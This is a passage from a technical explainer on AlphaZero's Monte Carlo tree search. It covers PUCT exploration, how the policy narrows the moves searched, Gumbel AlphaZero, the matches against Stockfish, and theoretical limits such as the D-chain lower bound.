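| 2 | 0.736 | 0.636 | 0.212 | A |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.779 | 0.260 | B |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.300 | B |
| 5 | 0.771 | 0.735 | 0.335 | A |
| 6 | 0.651 | 0.767 | 0.367 | B |
| 7 | 0.695 | 0.698 | 0.397 | B |
| 8 | 0.736 | 0.655 | 0.424 | A |
| 9 | 0.640 | 0.670 | 0.450 | B |
| 10 | 0.669 | 0.637 | 0.474 | A |

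In the first simulation, no move has a value yet, so the priors alone determine the order of the scores. A has the highest score, 1.5 × 0.6 × √1 / 1 = 0.9. In the second, A has one visit and a mean value of 0.1, and its score of 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.736 is still the highest. By the third, A's bonus has fallen enough that B has the highest score, so the program explores B and evaluates it at 0.4.

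At first, the search splits its visits between A and B. B's value is 0.3 higher, but A has twice the prior, so it gets twice the bonus when their visit counts are equal. After ten simulations, A and B have five visits each. C has none, although its score has risen at every step.

The search chooses B in the next two simulations. C's score first equals B's at the sixteenth simulation, when both are exactly 0.6. The search first visits C then, or one simulation later if the program breaks the tie in favour of B. After 800 simulations, B has about 714 visits, A about 80 and C 6.

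The number of visits to A keeps growing, but only in proportion to the square root of the total. After a million simulations, A would have about 3,000 visits, or 0.3 percent. UCT visits inferior moves less often in the long run. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the expected number of visits to such a move grows no faster than the logarithm of the total.

The value assumed for unvisited moves matters most at the start of the search. If unvisited moves counted as −1 in this example, the search would first visit B on the tenth simulation instead of the third.

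### Why the program plays the most visited move

When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the root move with the most visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version of UCT instead returns the move with the highest average value, Q, but a high average can rest on very few evaluations. Suppose one move has averaged 0.30 over 500 visits and another has returned 0.80 on its only visit. The 0.80 may be a network error that searching the opponent's replies would reveal.

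A high visit count is harder to get by chance than a high mean value. Under PUCT, each visit lowers a move's bonus, so a move can collect hundreds of visits only if its mean value stays high while the program explores the replies to it, or if its prior is very large. Coulom used similar reasoning inside the tree. When the move with the best value was not the most searched, he thought it wiser not to rely on that value.

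By the end of a long search, the most-visited move is usually also the one with the highest Q, because the search keeps simulating a move with the highest Q until its mean falls or its visit count catches up. The two criteria can disagree when a search is short or a good move emerges late. If the search in the example had stopped after five simulations, the program would have played A, with three visits and a mean of 0.1, although B had two visits and a mean of 0.4. Czech and colleagues therefore have their program use Q as well as visit counts to choose its move, so that it can switch sooner to a second candidate with a clearly better value. They report that this made the program stronger.

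*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows how the search changes as it grows. It includes snapshots of one search from a game against Stockfish, taken at intervals from 100 to a million simulations. AlphaZero considered advancing a pawn to c6 but eventually played a different pawn move, to d5.

In training games, the program chooses moves randomly only for the first 30 moves, according to the settings that Lai posted and Straka's description of them. After that, it plays the most visited move, as it does outside training.

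### Averaging and minimax

AlphaZero's search values a position at the average of all the evaluations made below it, including those of inferior moves, whereas minimax uses only the value of the best move. In the example, the average after ten simulations is 0.25, although the best move is worth 0.4. As more visits go to B, the average rises to about 0.37 after 800 simulations. The position's value therefore starts close to a plain average and moves towards the minimax value as visits concentrate on one move.

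In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging position evaluations suits a neural network, which can misjudge some positions for no obvious reason. These errors tend to cancel out in an average over a large part of the tree, whereas minimax carries the largest ones up to the root.

Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, all worth exactly 0, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 30 estimates will be about 0.2 on average, so a program that uses the maximum will wrongly evaluate the position as favorable. The average of the 30 estimates will typically be within 0.02 of the true value.

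Real errors are not independent, which weakens the argument. Coulom observed that the same reply often refutes several moves, so a program that overlooks it will overrate them all, and averaging cannot correct this.

Coulom also compared the mean with the maximum by recording how Crazy Stone's estimates changed as it searched 1,500 Go positions. After 128 simulations, the mean underestimated the value, with a typical error of 6.4 points on the Go board, while the maximum overestimated it, with a typical error of 41.7. The maximum became more accurate than the mean somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 simulations, and after 262,144 its error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the mean. Coulom took the "true" value to be Crazy Stone's own estimate after twice as many simulations, using a mixture of the two methods, so the experiment measured agreement with a longer search, not perfect play.

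Kocsis and Szepesvári found a similar advantage for averaging in artificial games with random results, where random sampling chose the wrong move less often when it averaged values than when it updated them by minimax. UCT did better still, and reached the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta, the standard minimax search.

Both experiments used noisy evaluations from random sampling. They support the idea that averaging helps when estimates are poor, but neither tested it with a trained network. Chess programs since then have shown that minimax and neural networks can work well together. Stockfish combines them and had a higher rating than Leela in April 2026, but the two programs differ in too many other ways to tell from their ratings which way of combining values is better.

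Because the search averages its evaluations, it responds slowly to a refutation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *UCT*, simple Monte Carlo search may prefer a losing move because only one or two replies refute it and the many others are harmless. PUCT reduces this problem because, once the program has found the refutation, it repeatedly selects that reply for the opponent, but the earlier evaluations stay in the average.

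Suppose White considers a move to which Black has 30 replies with equal priors. Twenty-nine of them return +0.5 for White, and one wins for Black and returns −1. If the program tries the winning reply last, White's average after one visit to each reply is +0.45. Minimax would change the value to −1 immediately. Under PUCT with c = 1.5, all the following visits go to the winning reply. Even so, the average falls below zero only after that reply has had 15 visits, and reaches −0.9 only after 406.

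White's search often stops exploring the move long before then, because another move looks better once its average drops a little. The abandoned move keeps a value that is far too high, but this does no harm if the program plays something else. The program may still play the move if the simulations run out before it finds the refutation, or before the refutation has had enough visits to outweigh the harmless replies.

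The same slowness helps when the −1 is wrong. If the network had misjudged that one position, minimax would reject a good move because of a single evaluation, while an average would barely change and further visits would correct the error. A checkmate is certain the first time the search reaches it, so averaging has no advantage there. Czech and colleagues therefore added a solver to their program that handles exact results separately. When the solver proves that a move loses by force, the program stops exploring that move and continues to average the estimates for the others.

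## How strongly the policy narrows the choice of moves

AlphaZero's search explores fewer moves than are legal, because the policy usually gives most of the total prior to a few moves. The more unevenly the policy divides the prior, the more the search narrows.

### The effective number of moves

The entropy of the policy in position s is

H = −Σ P(s,a) · ln P(s,a)

where the sum runs over all legal moves. Its exponential, e^H, acts as an effective number of moves. If k moves share the prior equally, e^H is exactly k, and if one move has the whole prior, it is 1. Researchers who work on language models call the same quantity perplexity.

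| Priors | Legal moves | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, and 32 moves sharing 0.2 | 35 | 6.8 |
| 0.6, 0.25, 0.1, and 32 moves sharing 0.05 | 35 | 3.3 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 3 | 2.5 |

The effective number can replace the branching factor in estimates of a tree's size. When a player picks moves at random according to the priors, the entropies of successive choices add, so the effective numbers multiply. With three effective moves in every position, six plies give about 3^6 = 729 typical lines, compared with 1.8 billion lines in a full tree at b = 35.

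A budget of n simulations therefore reaches a depth of about ln n / ln b plies, where b is either the number of legal moves or the effective number:

| Simulations | Go, b = 250 | Chess, b = 35 | Three effective moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (one training search) | 1.2 plies | 1.9 plies | 6.1 plies |
| 4.8 million (a minute of chess) | 2.8 plies | 4.3 plies | 14.0 plies |

The figure of three is illustrative, and the real number varies by position. An obvious recapture may bring it close to 1, while a quiet opening position may have many reasonable moves. The depths also assume that the search fills the tree evenly. A real search visits the lines with the best values more often, so the main line runs deeper than the table suggests and most others stop sooner.

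### How long a neglected move waits

The extra depth comes at the expense of moves with low priors. PUCT's exploration bonus determines how long they wait for their first visit.

Take a position in which one move has collected nearly all of the N visits so far. That move's bonus has shrunk almost to nothing, so its score is roughly its mean value. An unvisited move with prior p has a bonus of c·p·√N on top of whatever value the program assumes for unvisited moves. If the leader's mean value exceeds that assumed value by a gap g, the unvisited move catches up when c·p·√N = g, which gives

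N ≈ (g / (c·p))²

The table uses a gap of 0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1. The last column replaces the fixed c with AlphaZero's c, which grows during the search.

| Prior of the move | Wait with c = 1.5 | Time at 80,000 simulations a second | Wait with AlphaZero's c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 simulations | 0.005 seconds | about 550 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.5 seconds | about 22,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4 million | 50 seconds | about 460,000 |

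With a fixed c, the search takes a hundred times as many simulations to first try a move if its prior is ten times smaller. A training search of 800 simulations would barely reach the move with a prior of 0.01 and would not reach the other two.

The formula ignores the leader's remaining bonus. If the leader's prior is 0.6, including this bonus raises the estimate from 400 to about 510. The error is proportionally larger in short searches. In the three-move example of the previous section, move C had a prior of 0.1 and the leader was worth 0.4, so the formula predicts a first visit to C after about 7 simulations. It actually took 16, because the leader still had a sizeable bonus.

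The formula also treats the gap as constant, but if the search discovers a problem with the leading move, the gap shrinks and the search tries the other moves sooner. The size of the gap depends on the value the program assumes for unvisited moves. The gap is 0.3 in AlphaZero, which assumes 0, but 1.3 in a program that counts unvisited moves as losses, as Czech and colleagues' does. With their starting value of 2.5 for c, the search first tries a move with a policy probability of 0.01 after about 2,700 simulations.

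One visit may not be enough, because the first evaluation of a sacrifice often reflects only the lost material, and the program has to return several times to find the compensation. If the gap g stays the same, the k-th visit comes after about (k·g / (c·p))² simulations, k² times as many as the first visit takes. The move with probability 0.01 therefore gets its tenth visit only after 40,000 simulations.

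N counts visits to the position where the choice arises, so the search takes longer to try low-prior moves deeper in the tree. In a search of 4.8 million simulations, a position that receives 1 percent of them has 48,000 visits. With c = 1.5, that is barely enough for the search to try a reply with a prior of 0.001 once, even if that reply refutes the whole line.

### Postponing a move and pruning it

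PUCT can postpone a move without permanently excluding it from the search, as pruning would. Every legal move has a prior above zero, and the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing, so a search that ran long enough would visit them all.

In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) show that when PUCT chooses between two slot machines, the worse one's share of the pulls shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of pulls, but PUCT never stops choosing it entirely.

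Stockfish prunes branches with alpha-beta, which removes only those that provably cannot affect the result, but Silver and colleagues also list pruning rules that rest on assumptions. Null-move pruning lets a player pass during the search and cuts the branch if the position is still good enough for that player, because a real move should be at least as good as a pass. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the position worse. Futility pruning assumes a limit on how much a move can change the evaluation. Stockfish also searches unpromising moves to a smaller depth, which is closer to what AlphaZero does.

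For a fixed number of simulations, giving a move a very low prior can have the same effect as pruning it. In an 800-simulation search, a move with a prior of 0.0001 has no more influence than a pruned one. The difference appears when the program gets more time, because the search can then try the low-prior move but not a pruned one.

### A compromise between values and priors

PUCT began as a handmade rule, but its visit counts turn out to approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the search drives the shares of visits towards the policy y that maximises

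Σ y(a)·Q(s,a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value of a move drawn from y, which is highest when y puts all its probability on the move with the best Q. The second part penalizes y for differing from the prior P. It is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P, y), which is the sum of P(s,a)·ln(P(s,a)/y(a)) over the moves. The divergence is zero when y equals the prior and grows as the two move apart. The weight λ is c·√N divided by the sum of N and the number of legal moves, so it falls roughly as c/√N in a long search. The best y therefore stays near the prior early in the search and later depends almost entirely on the values.

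The solution is

y(a) = λ · P(s,a) / (α − Q(s,a))

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Frankston and Howard explain why PUCT leads there. Apart from the 1 in the denominator of the bonus, a move's PUCT score equals the rate at which the objective rises when that move's share increases. At the optimum all these scores must be equal, because otherwise shifting some share from a low-scoring move to a high-scoring one would improve the result. PUCT always visits the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that move's bonus, so the scores tend to converge.

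For the three-move example, with λ = 1.5/√N, the formula gives these shares:

| Visits | A (prior 0.6, value 0.1) | B (prior 0.3, value 0.4) | C (prior 0.1, value −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 73% | 2.3% |
| 800 | 10% | 89% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 97% | 0.25% |

For 800 visits, this amounts to 80 for A, 713 for B and 7 for C. The simulated search gave them 80, 714 and 6.

The narrowing is soft because the penalty, KL(P, y), becomes infinite if any move with a positive prior has a share of zero. The optimum therefore gives every such move a positive share. For a weak move, that share is about c·p/(g·√N), which amounts to one visit out of N when N reaches (g/(c·p))², the waiting time found above.

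Swapping P and y in the penalty makes the solution proportional to P(s,a)·e^(Q(s,a)/λ), so a weak move's share falls exponentially as λ shrinks. Frankston and Howard suspect that this would penalise the least favoured moves too much.

The theorem does not show that the priors or the values are right. Its target also changes during the search, because Q changes. Even if the target were fixed, the visit shares might not match it exactly, because visits come in whole numbers. Grill and colleagues proved that, with a fixed target, k legal moves and N simulations, each move's share is within (k − 1)/(k + N) of its target, after a small adjustment that adds one visit to every move. With 35 moves, this limit is about 4 percentage points after 800 simulations but 85 after five.

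They therefore computed the ideal shares directly and used them to choose moves, guide the search and train the policy. They tested this on Atari games and simulated robot control, using MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, their version did much better than the original MuZero with five simulations per move, and the two performed comparably from about 24. The researchers expected the gains to carry over to AlphaZero because it uses the same search.

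Frankston and Howard built a different search, RMCTS, on the same formula. At each position, it divides the simulations among the moves in proportion to their priors. It then works back up the tree, using the ideal shares to combine the values. Because the values don't affect the tree's shape, the program can send all the positions at one depth to the network together. When searching from a single position, it was often more than 40 times faster than the usual search.

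Under this layout, a move with prior p receives about p·N of the N simulations, whatever its value. A move with a prior of 0.001 can therefore expect its first visit after about 1,000 simulations, compared with 40,000 in the PUCT example. However, bad moves with high priors also receive their full share of simulations.

In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations on each side, RMCTS lost by an average of four discs. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time. All three games tested, Othello, Connect Four, and Dots and Boxes, are much smaller than chess, so the results do not show whether RMCTS's speed would make up for its weaker play with equal simulations in games where good play depends on long, narrow lines.

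### Noise at the root

To counter the neglect of some moves, AlphaZero adds random noise to the root priors during training. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1, and a parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. With values this small, a few random moves receive most of the noise in each search and the rest get almost none.

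In AlphaGo Zero, each move's prior at the root was one quarter noise and three quarters the network's policy. AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's settings unless its paper states otherwise, and the paper gives no different weight for the noise.

With the same gap of 0.3 and c = 1.5, a chess move needs a prior of about 0.007 to receive a visit within 800 simulations. If a move has a prior of 0.001 and there are 35 legal moves, the noise raises its prior to that level in roughly three searches out of ten. If the move turns out to be good, the search visits it more often, and training then raises its prior.

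The noise changes only the priors at the root, so it does not raise the low prior of a reply deeper in the same search. It can raise that prior when a training game reaches the position where the reply is legal, because that position is then the root. AlphaZero adds no noise in match play, so the search may need many simulations before it tries a move that training has left with a very low prior.

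Noise also diverts simulations to moves that are mostly bad, and it does not guarantee improvement. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) points out that adding noise to a policy that is already optimal can make it worse.

### Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka and colleagues wanted a search that improves on the policy even with very few simulations. Concentrating on the moves with the highest priors does not ensure this. In their counterexample, three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. A player who draws moves at random from the policy picks the third move a fifth of the time, for an average value of 0.2. A program that uses its two simulations on the two moves with the highest priors, then plays the better of them, always scores 0.

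Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, samples the moves instead. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior. The move with the highest total is a random draw from the policy, and the moves with the n highest totals are a sample of n different moves. After evaluating these, the program adds an increasing function of each move's value to its original total and plays the move with the highest new total.

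The guarantee holds because adding the values can only replace the winning move with one of higher value. Before the values are added, the winner is a random draw from the policy, so the move finally chosen is worth at least as much, on average, as a move drawn from the policy. In the counterexample, a sample of two contains the good move 49 percent of the time, so the average value rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

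This guarantee holds only if the search evaluates the sampled moves correctly. In chess and Go the values are estimates, so the search can still choose a move it has misjudged. The guarantee also applies only on average over many draws, and it compares the search with a random draw from the policy, which is a weaker baseline than a full AlphaZero search. Still, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes provable improvement over the prior as unusual among tree searches, many of which are mainly heuristics.

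When the simulation budget allows more than one visit per move, Gumbel AlphaZero uses Sequential Halving at the root. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, it runs four rounds of about 50 simulations, divides each round's simulations equally among the remaining moves, and drops the worse half of the moves after each round.

Unlike PUCT, this method prunes moves. A move that is outside the sample, or is eliminated in an early round, gets no further root visits in that search, however long the search lasts. In training, new random numbers give the move another chance in the next search. In their Go evaluation games, Danihelka and colleagues set the random numbers to zero, so the sample contained only the moves with the highest priors.

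Gumbel AlphaZero also changes what the policy learns. In AlphaZero, a move with no visits has a training target of zero, so training lowers its prior even though the search found no evidence against it. Gumbel AlphaZero assigns unvisited moves the policy's average value in the position, so a lack of visits does not count against them. Training then raises the priors of moves that did better than average and lowers the priors of those that did worse.

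On a 9 by 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions matched or slightly exceeded the originals on full-size Go and chess. AlphaZero's heuristics therefore hurt performance mainly when there are few simulations compared with the number of possible moves.

The Gumbel method gives value estimates more weight as the most visited move collects visits, but it uses the same weight for every move in the position, so an estimate based on two visits counts as much as one based on a hundred. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives each move its own weight, which rises with the move's visits because its estimate becomes more reliable.

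After equal training on 9 by 9 Go, this raised the average rating across five training runs by 108 points. Adding a network output that estimates each move's value separately increased the lead to 277 points. With fixed networks, the full version was also the strongest of the Gumbel and PUCT variants tested at every search budget, in both 9 by 9 Go and chess.

The word "optimal" in the title refers to an objective that treats evaluation errors as unbiased and independent. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, that assumption fails, and more visits to similar positions would make the program more confident in the same mistake.

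### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The best-known evidence that searching selectively helps is the 100-game chess match in the 2017 preprint. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, 875 times as many. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with White, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 to 36 corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points.

Silver and colleagues attributed this to the network, which concentrates the search on promising lines. They also tested both programs at different thinking times and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did. This result challenged the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess.

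Critics of the match conditions included Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. The match used Stockfish 8, which was about a year old, and a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves to use on critical ones. It ran on 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing results it might need again. At 70 million positions a second, it would search 4.2 billion positions in a minute, leaving about a quarter of a byte of that memory for each.

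DeepMind answered most of these objections in its 2018 paper with a 1,000-game match. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory for its stored results. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The result confirmed that AlphaZero was stronger, although the score implies a lead of only about 50 Elo points.

The programs' hardware is harder to compare. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised processors and Stockfish on ordinary ones, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two. One evaluation by AlphaZero's large network also takes far more arithmetic than one by Stockfish's handwritten formula. The ratio of 1 to 875 therefore compares the number of positions searched, not the amount of computation. The match also does not isolate the effect of the priors, because the programs differed in how they evaluated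 positions and combined the values.

### Leela and Stockfish in 2026

Stockfish has since adopted part of AlphaZero's approach. According to Danihelka and colleagues, Leela Chess Zero won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2019, and all the top conventional programs soon replaced their handwritten evaluations with a type of small neural network first developed for shogi. A move changes only a few of this network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of the previous calculation. This makes the network fast enough for an alpha-beta search of many millions of positions a second.

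Stockfish has won every TCEC season since mid-2020, twelve in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The run began shortly before Stockfish adopted its network, so the network cannot explain all of it. These are its most recent results in the main TCEC finals:

| Final | Dates | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
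| Season 28 | June–September 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| Cup 16 | January 2026 | Leela | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Season 29 | January–April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Leela did not reach the Season 29 final. Its place went to Reckless, which combines alpha-beta search with a small network, as Stockfish does. But Leela scored 50 percent in its few games against Stockfish in the qualifying division, according to a post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). One of Leela's 36 losses in Season 28 occurred because it ran out of time in a drawn position, which *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) attributes to a probable bug.

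According to the African Chess Confederation, the organisers choose openings that favour one side, because the best programs would otherwise draw too often, and the opponents take turns playing the better side. The many decisive games therefore do not mean that the programs play less accurately than in 2017, and the draw rates are not comparable with those of the AlphaZero match.

The size of Stockfish's lead depends on the test. The April 2026 ratings quoted earlier put it 208 points ahead of Leela. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* lists Stockfish at 4,093 and Leela at 4,080 in a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. That 13-point gap is smaller than Leela's 21-point margin of error, so it doesn't show which is stronger. Leela ran on a single inexpensive graphics card, and its strength depends heavily on the card used.

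Stockfish's tournament lead is no argument against selectivity, because its handwritten rules also leave out most of the game tree.

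## What a finished search establishes about a move

When a search ends, AlphaZero has a visit count and a mean value for each move it tried. Three claims about the move it then plays are easy to confuse: that the search visited it most, that it is best according to the network's evaluations, and that it is a best move in the game.

The most-visited move, the move with the highest mean value and the best move can all be different. In the three-move search from the section on PUCT, after five simulations, move A had the most visits and move B had the highest mean value. Move C had no visits, so it might have forced checkmate without the search finding it.

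### Most visited and best evaluated

A finished search establishes which move it visited most. Whether that move is also best by the network's evaluations depends on the length of the search, because visits follow a compromise between values and priors. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* gives a formula for that compromise, which can be used to estimate how long a strong prior can keep an inferior move the most visited.

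Suppose two moves have priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the move with the low prior is consistently worth 0.1 more. With c = 1.5, that move overtakes the other in visits only after about 576 simulations. If it is worth only 0.02 more, it needs about 14,400 simulations, far more than the 800 in a training search.

A program could find the best move within the finished tree by putting the network's values on the outermost positions and running minimax. This takes little computation, since the tree is already in memory. However, the next simulation could change the answer, and errors in the network's values could make it wrong.

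A finished search can establish that a move is best in the game only if the values at the outer edge of the search tree are accurate enough to rank the moves correctly. In most chess and Go positions, nearly all of these values are estimates rather than results of finished games.

### Convergence in the limit

Kocsis and Szepesvári gave a mathematical argument that UCT, the forerunner of PUCT that has no priors, eventually finds the best move. They considered games of limited length, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and an exploration bonus scaled up in proportion to the length. They stated that the probability of returning a wrong move in these games falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

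In a position one move from the end of the game, UCT keeps trying every move but gives the inferior ones a shrinking share of its visits, so the position's average value approaches the value of its best move. The same then happens one move earlier, and so on up to the root.

The published proof has a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that one step treats certain random quantities as independent when they are not, because the search's later choices depend on its earlier results. The proof also requires the averages to converge faster than they are likely to.

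Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a modified version of UCT. In this version, a move visited s times from a position visited t times gets a bonus proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), without the logarithm in UCT's bonus. They note that AlphaGo Zero's bonus, t^(1/2)/s, is similar, but their theorem doesn't cover that bonus or the use of priors. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a later analysis that also uses bonuses without a logarithm.

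The repaired theorem also shows that if the estimates at the edge of the tree are off by at most ε, the value at the root after n simulations is off by at most δ·ε plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. More simulations reduce only the second term. The factor δ is below 1 because the theorem covers problems in which later rewards count for less. In chess, a win is worth the same on move 20 as on move 80, so an error at the edge of the tree can reach the root without shrinking.

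Convergence in the limit means that for any tolerance there is some number of simulations that is enough. It does not say what the number is, and a program cannot read it off its own visit counts. Even taken at face value, the 2006 theorem gives no useful figure. Its bound on the probability of error after t simulations is

C · (1/t)^((ρ/2)·(Δ/36)²)

where Δ is the difference in value between the best move and the next best, and C and ρ are constants that the theorem does not specify. If ρ is 1 and Δ is 0.1, the exponent is about 0.000004. Halving the bound then takes about 2^259,000 times as many simulations. The program would also have to know Δ, which it could work out only if it already knew the values of the moves.

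UCT did much better than this in experiments. On artificial game trees with random payoffs, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that it needed on the order of b^(d/2) simulations to settle on the right move, which is the square root of the number of lines. If the same were true of chess, a typical game of 80 plies would require 35^40 simulations, or about 10^62. At AlphaZero's speed, that would take about 10^49 years.

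### The D-chain

UCT can perform far worse on some trees than on random ones. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, designed a simple tree, now known as the D-chain, to show how badly it can perform. A single player moves along a chain of D steps and can leave or continue at each one. Each exit gives a slightly smaller reward than the one before it, and the full reward is at the end of the chain.

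With D = 20, leaving at once gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the next step gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last exit. Continuing all 20 times gives 1. The right first move is therefore to continue, but after that move the search finds only rewards below 0.95 until it reaches the end.

Orseau and Munos (2024) extended the argument to AlphaZero's rule in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. They gave each of the two moves a prior of 0.5 and set PUCT's constant to 4, so the product of the constant and the prior, which they call c, is 2.

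Consider the simulation that first reaches the prize. At every step, PUCT must give continuing at least as high a score as leaving. All the payoffs seen so far from continuing are at least 1/20 below the payoff of the current exit, so the exploration bonus has to make up the difference. If the current position has m visits and the next position on the chain has n, this requires

2 · √m / (1 + n) ≥ 1/20

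and therefore

m ≥ ((n + 1) / 40)²

The number of visits a position needs thus grows with the square of the number that the next position needs. While n is small, squaring requires few visits, since (101/40)² is only about 6, but another requirement applies. Leaving has the higher value and an equal prior, so it must have had at least as many visits as continuing, which makes m at least twice n. The count therefore doubles at each step back from the prize until it reaches the low thousands, after which squaring requires more visits than doubling does.

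Working back from the prize with both requirements, and including the exit's own bonus, gives these minimum numbers of visits:

| Steps left to the prize | Visits the position needs first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 10 | about 8,000 |
| 12 | about 2.2 million |
| 15 | about 10^28 |
| 20 (the root) | about 10^807 |

Orseau and Munos give a lower bound of 2^2048 simulations (about 10^616) for the root. The general formula they print gives only 2^256 for these settings. The larger figure appears to come from using natural logarithms where the formula uses base 2, but the table confirms that it is still a valid lower bound. Even 2^256 simulations, about 10^77, would be far more than could be run.

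Coquelin and Munos's original proof had a different error. They applied the squaring starting at the last step, where a position has only two visits, but with payoffs between 0 and 1 the squares at first shrink instead of growing. Orseau and Munos fixed this by letting the count double until it is large enough. They also confirmed that UCT does even worse than AlphaZero's rule, with a bound that is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the length of the chain.

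A breadth-first search, which examines every line to a given depth, needs about 2^20 steps for a full binary tree of depth 20. That is roughly a million positions, which would take about 13 seconds at AlphaZero's speed. PUCT fails here because the early evidence favors the wrong move and the evidence that would correct it lies many steps deep. A large branching factor cannot be the cause, since each position has only two moves.

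The visit counts do not reveal this. After a million simulations, the first exit has more than 95 percent of the visits and the highest mean value, so it is the best move according to all the evidence from the search, even though it is the wrong move.

AlphaZero's factor c grows during the search, but this barely helps, because c grows only logarithmically while the requirement squares at every step.

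Coquelin and Munos attributed the failure to excessive optimism. With slot machines, UCB1's score is a reliable upper limit on a machine's average payout because every pull is a fair sample. In a tree, a move's payoffs depend on how well the search has so far chosen among the moves below it, so the score can be lower than the move's true value. Coquelin and Munos proposed a larger bonus that makes the score a true upper limit with high probability. This protects against the D-chain, but the search loses most of its selectivity because it divides its visits almost evenly for a time that grows exponentially with depth.

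Other selection rules work better on this tree. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) compares several searches on a ten-step chain. UCT settled on the first exit, while an existing method called MENTS quickly found the prize. MENTS chooses moves at random with a preference for high values, and adds a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

When Painter and colleagues cut the final prize to 0.5, so that leaving at once was correct, MENTS with the same settings recommended continuing because its reward for variety made the long chain look better than it was. They therefore designed two methods that keep the random choices but recommend a move by its estimated payoff alone. They proved that the expected loss from following the recommendation falls exponentially with the number of simulations. However, the rate depends on the tree, so the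 theorem still does not provide a rule for when to stop searching.

### How far the bound carries over to real games

The calculation assumes that the network provides no useful guidance. If the network gave continuing a prior of 0.99 at every step, PUCT would follow the chain directly and reach the prize on its twentieth simulation, even if the network valued every unfinished position at 0. Value estimates close to 1 for the positions on the chain would also help, because continuing would no longer look worse than leaving.

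A misleading prior increases the number of visits needed. If continuing toward the prize had a prior of 0.01, the search would have to visit a position two steps from the prize about 33,000 times before reaching the prize, and a position three steps away about 1.7 billion times. With equal priors, those positions need 6 and 14 visits.

The bound also depends on the search repeatedly following lines that it has already finished. If every exit ends the game, the whole tree has only 41 positions, and the search wastes nearly all its simulations collecting the same payoffs again. Orseau and Munos acknowledge that their bound does not apply to a program that never revisits a finished line. Such a program would add a new position with each simulation and cover the entire tree within 40 simulations. To make the bound cover such programs, they suggest replacing each exit with an endless subtree in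 which every position has the same value.

A finished chess game is a win, a draw or a loss, so it cannot provide twenty exits with twenty different payoffs, as the D-chain does. The network's estimates could still create a similar pattern, for example in a long combination that gives up a little more material at every move and ends in checkmate. The D-chain proves that PUCT can have no general guarantee at a practical number of simulations, but it does not show how often chess or Go positions resemble the chain.

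### Traps in chess

Short forced losses are a more realistic test. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied these as "search traps" in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. A move falls into a level-k trap if the opponent can then force a win within k plies. In chess, a move that allows mate in three falls into a level-5 trap.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that traps were common in 200 grandmaster chess games. They checked the position in each game after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies. After 47 plies, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less in roughly 12 percent of the positions. They thought such traps were very unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board, while a single square can decide a chess game.

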